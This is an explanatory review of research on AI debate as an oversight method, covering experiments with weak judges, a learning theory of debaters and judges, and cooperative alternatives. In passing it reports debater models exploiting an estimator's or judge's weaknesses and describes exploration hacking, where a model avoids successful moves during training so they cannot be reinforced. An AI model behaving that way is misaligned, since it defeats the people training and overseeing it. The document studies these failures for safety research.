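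One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how hard it is to tell a good critique from a persuasive one. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after one critique and 0% after another. On a small network with two branches, the formula gives 6, and the second critique said the correct value is 4. Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong, but the correct value is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict because of a wrong calculation.

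Elasky and colleagues tested untrained debaters, and their critic was free to agree with a solution. Where debate helped, it was mostly because the judge accepted wrong answers less often. The rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. On programming problems, a second model arguing for the answer didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain came from criticism and not just from more text. A trainer would want this pattern, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake. But these results are for a critic that had never been rewarded for winning, and DeepMind's critic also conceded often early in training.

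*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above some minimum level of ability. DeepMind's result seems to conflict with this, since its weakened judge gained more from an extra turn than its standard judge did. But the weakened judge was still a fairly capable model with its reasoning switched off, so it may have been well above that minimum.

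Small debaters can fail even when the rules are more careful. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on questions about long stories. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover picks the one it thinks the estimator has misjudged most. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check directly. In theory this stops the prover from hiding an error in a claim too hard to check, but in practice the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

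Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium don't ensure that training will reach the equilibrium. The concern is reasonable, but their experiment is a weak test of it. Training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates to learn a complicated game.

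## When opponents teach less than partners: a theory of learning through debate

Guan and Hou's doubt about whether training reaches an equilibrium also applies to the PSPACE result, which assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues only hoped that self-play would come close to perfect play, and they described one way it might fail, in which agents learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list four claims a developer would have to defend before calling a debate-trained model safe. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

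In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem. Debaters can play perfectly only if they know which arguments the judge accepts, and at the start they don't. They study how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn this. In one example, opposed debaters keep giving wrong answers indefinitely, while cooperating debaters give at most one. This result depends heavily on how the theory defines good play.

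### Mistakes, losses and regret

Learning takes place over *T* rounds. In each round:

1. A question arrives with two possible answers.
2. The proposer picks an answer.
3. The proposer argues for that answer and the responder argues against it.
4. The judge names an answer, and both debaters hear this verdict.

Nobody tells the debaters the right answer. They start with a list of possible judges, one of which is the real one. For every judge on the list and every question, there is exactly one answer that a proposer can defend successfully whatever the responder says, and the theory defines this as the right answer. A judge can still reach the wrong verdict if the debaters argue badly.

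The theory keeps three scores:

- A mistake is a round in which the proposer's answer is wrong.
- A loss is a round that a debater loses. The proposer loses if the verdict differs from its answer, and the responder loses if the verdict matches it.
- Regret counts the losses that a debater could have avoided by knowing the judge. The proposer could have avoided all of its losses. The responder can do nothing against a right answer with an unbeatable argument, so those rounds don't count towards its regret.

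This regret differs from the one in fictitious play, which compares a player with its best fixed choice.

The trainer cares about mistakes, but the debaters only find out who won. Regret connects the two:

mistakes ≤ proposer's regret + responder's regret

Whenever the proposer gives a wrong answer, the responder has a winning reply. If the responder uses it, the proposer suffers an avoidable loss, and if not, the responder does. So two debaters with little regret make few mistakes between them.

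### One question, two answers, two arguments

The treasure chest puzzle can illustrate the smallest example. Suppose the proposer can't do the sum and has to learn from the judge's verdicts whether 595 or 560 is right. It can support its answer with a table or a diagram. The judge understands only one of these, and the debaters don't know which. If the proposer uses the one the judge understands, the judge works out the right answer from it, whatever the debaters claim. Otherwise, the judge accepts whatever answer the responder gives.

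There are four possible judges, since either answer could be right and the judge could understand either kind of argument. If 595 is right and the judge understands tables, these are the verdicts:

| Proposer's argument | Responder names 595 | Responder names 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 595 | 595 |
| Diagram | 595 | 560 |

The proposer also has four options, because it can combine either answer with either argument. Its strategy is to pick one at random, keep it for as long as it wins, and replace it with an untried one after a loss. Lechner and colleagues show that this minimises its losses in the worst case. What happens next depends on the responder:

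| Proposer's choice | Responder always contradicts | Responder always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 595 with a table | Wins, stays right | Wins, stays right |
| 595 with a diagram | Loses, tries another | Wins, stays right |
| 560 with a table | Loses, tries another | Loses, tries another |
| 560 with a diagram | Loses, tries another | Wins, stays wrong |

Against a responder that contradicts, the proposer keeps losing until it proposes 595 with a table. It is equally likely to lose zero, one, two or three times first, so it loses 1.5 times on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1.5. It is actually 1, because one of the three losing options has the right answer and doesn't count as a mistake.

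Against a responder that agrees, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with 560 and a diagram. If it does, it wins every round with the wrong answer, so the expected number of mistakes is at least *T*/4. It can also get stuck on 560 and a diagram after first losing with 560 and a table, which adds a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. In total, a third of runs get stuck on the wrong answer. Over 900 rounds, that is about 300 mistakes on average instead of 1.

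The agreeing responder is optimal by worst-case loss, even though it is bad at its job. In the worst case, the proposer starts with the right answer and an unbeatable argument, and the responder loses all *T* rounds whatever it says, so every policy has the same worst-case loss. Regret excludes these unavoidable losses. The contradicting responder then has zero regret, while the agreeing one can have as much as *T*.

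Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it rewards a responder for the rounds it actually wins. A responder that sometimes contradicted the proposer would win some of those rounds, and training would make it contradict more often. It would stay the same only if it never contradicted the proposer. Buhl and colleagues worry about a similar problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful moves during training so that they can't be reinforced. They know of no reliable way to rule it out.

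### Opponents and partners

Regret doesn't solve everything either. In a second example, one special question has an unknown answer, but the judge always gives the right verdict on it regardless of the arguments. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions. The debaters know that the answer to each of these is "no", but they don't know which of two arguments will defend it, and this can differ from one question to the next. If the proposer picks the wrong argument, the judge sides with the responder.

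Partners who want to make as few mistakes as possible find this easy. They answer "no" to every ordinary question, guess the first time the special question comes up, and repeat the judge's verdict after that, so they make at most one mistake.

An opposed proposer also answers the ordinary questions correctly, but it has to guess which argument to use, so it loses half of these debates to a responder that contradicts it. If all the questions are ordinary and different, no proposer can guarantee fewer than *T*/2 losses on average, so *T*/2 is the best possible worst-case regret. A proposer that tosses a coin every time it gets the special question also loses *T*/2 on average, so it meets the standard, but it makes *T*/2 mistakes on average if the special question comes up in every round.

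The proposer fails to learn here because it doesn't use verdicts it has already heard. The intuitive explanation, that opponents hide the most revealing arguments, doesn't apply because the verdict on the special question doesn't depend on the arguments. The proposer still meets the worst-case standard because the ordinary questions could have caused it just as much regret. Another proposer could repeat the first verdict on the special question, meet the same standard and make at most one mistake. The paper's introduction says that opposed debaters cannot learn in such cases, but the proof shows only that some opposed debaters with optimal worst-case regret fail to learn.

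Another example from the same paper shows more clearly how an opponent can withhold information. The debaters face a single yes-or-no question and have 20 arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says so, or the answer is "yes" and the judge says so whenever either debater uses one particular argument. Partners can try two new arguments per round and finish in 10 rounds. When the debaters are opponents, whichever one wants the judge to say "no" repeats an argument that has already failed, because a new one might lead the judge to say "yes". Only the other debater explores, so the search can take 20 rounds, but opposition doesn't prevent learning.

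*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) goes further and argues that competitive incentives lead to uninformative messages, while collaborating debaters leave their disagreements visible to the judge. That can't be true of competition in general, since the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained made their judge more accurate.

Treating the debaters as partners also assumes away much of the problem debate is meant to solve. The partners in this theory aim to avoid mistakes, but a trainer without known answers can't tell when they have done so, and so can't reward it. The trainer could reward both debaters when the judge accepts the proposer's answer, but then neither would have an incentive to expose a wrong one. The partners' score is therefore best treated as a benchmark for how much an ideal learner could learn from the verdicts. Lechner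 and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating agents might be promising, but don't say what reward would make the agents cooperate honestly.

### A test of cooperation without training

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with real models. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

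| What the judge read | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help from the strong models | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and test. But debate scored no better than the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two answers, one of which was always right. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation.

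The judge also rarely had to choose between answers in the cooperative version. The models agreed at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. The result mostly shows which model gave way, and if both settle on the wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. With stronger judges, debate was ahead of cooperation by about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are generally honest, and they didn't train them. Cooperation may be a good way for honest models to combine what they know, but this experiment can't show whether it would still work if training rewarded models based on the judge's verdict.

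### A few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the judge always follows its own standards. Lechner and colleagues also ask what happens to partners if the judge departs from those standards in up to *k* rounds.

The answer depends on how hard the class of possible judges is to learn. The debate learning dimension, *d*, measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of mistakes that the best partners with a deterministic strategy can be forced to make when every verdict follows the judge's standards. Calculating *d* involves drawing a tree of everything the debaters could do and every verdict they could hear. Because nobody reveals the right answers, the debaters have to remember all their past answers and count how many would be wrong under each judge that is still possible.

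In the example with 20 arguments, *d* is 5. Partners can alternate between "yes" and "no" during their 10 rounds of searching, so half of their answers are wrong whichever answer is right. After that they know the answer.

Now suppose that the right answer is "yes", but the judge wrongly says "no" the first 10 times the debaters use the revealing argument. To be sure of finding that argument, they have to try all 20 arguments 11 times each, which takes 110 rounds. Until then, they can't reliably tell whether the judge is wrong or the answer really is "no". In general, Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In this example, their calculation gives about 50 expected mistakes in the first 200 rounds, so wrong verdicts in at most 5% of rounds lead to mistakes in about 25%. With 100 arguments, *d* is 25, and wrong verdicts in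 only 1% of rounds can lead to mistakes in about 25%.

Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive to false feedback. The learner hears the supposedly right answer after every guess. If *k* of these answers are false, a good learner makes about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so over time its error rate approaches the rate of false answers. A debater hears only a verdict on one exchange, and a single false verdict can hide the one exchange that would have settled the question.

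If *k* verdicts are wrong, partners can limit their mistakes to at most 16*kd* on average, for any class of judges. They run 4*k* copies of a learner designed for a perfect judge and answer by majority vote. In each round, one randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments, and only that copy learns from the verdict. The wrong verdicts can mislead at most *k* copies, so at least three-quarters of the copies learn only from correct verdicts.

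The lower bound relies on errors that come at exactly the wrong moments, whereas random errors can do little lasting harm below a certain rate. If the judge in the 20-argument example made mistakes at random 5% of the time, trying each argument a few times would usually reveal the right one. In another example from the paper, every question has the same answer, and three of the four pairs of arguments lead to the right verdict. Partners who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random tenth of rounds, 67.5% of verdicts are right and the majority still leads to the right answer. If it does so in a third of rounds, only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of verdicts are right, and the debaters can learn nothing from them.

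Language model judges probably fall between these extremes. Their errors aren't timed to block learning, but they aren't random either, and Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse juries may reduce the harm from systematic errors.

### When debaters can search the judge's preferences

Two earlier analyses are more encouraging because they give the debaters much more information. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff for every pair of messages. There are far too many possible messages to list, so each debater consults an oracle, a procedure that searches all *N* of them for the best response to what the opponent has said so far.

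An exact best-response oracle doesn't guarantee low regret, because in some games every efficient method that uses one has regret of order √*N*, where *N* is the number of possible messages. If random noise is added to the payoffs, as in smooth fictitious play, regret over *T* rounds grows only with √(*T* log *N*). Doubling the length of the messages doubles log *N*, which raises this bound by 41%. As regret per round shrinks, the average play in a zero-sum game approaches an equilibrium.

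Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, add the assumption that a small set of *r* messages, which might be the grammatical and relevant arguments, earns more than the rest whatever the opponent says. Their algorithm builds a list of good messages by repeatedly asking the oracle for better replacements for the ones it already uses. They bound a stricter kind of regret, which also counts what a debater would have gained by consistently replacing one message with another. The bound grows with √(*T r*³ log *r*) and does not depend on the number of bad messages. With 10 good messages and constant factors ignored, it becomes informative after about 2,300 rounds.

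These results are consistent with those of Lechner and colleagues because the oracle already has the judge's standards built in, so the debaters never have to learn them from isolated verdicts on new questions. Both analyses also prove convergence to an equilibrium of the game the judge defines, and that equilibrium is only as truthful as the judge.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps, using GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 questions about stories. The judge chose the right answer more often when they added noise to the scores shown to the debaters and randomness to the debaters' replies (*p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they tried three versions, and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for that. They also didn't train the debaters, so the test provides little evidence about convergence.

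Debaters trained with a frozen model as judge get more feedback than a single verdict but less than an oracle would provide. Kenton and colleagues' judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange, and Arnesen and colleagues' trainer compared four versions of each debate. Neither method could search every possible argument, but both could get more feedback on the same question, which the protocol of Lechner and colleagues doesn't guarantee. Language models also start with some knowledge of what judges find convincing, so they have fewer possibilities to rule out. Human verdicts take time and money, so trainers can collect far fewer repeats, and the difficulties of learning from isolated verdicts are likely to matter most with human judges.
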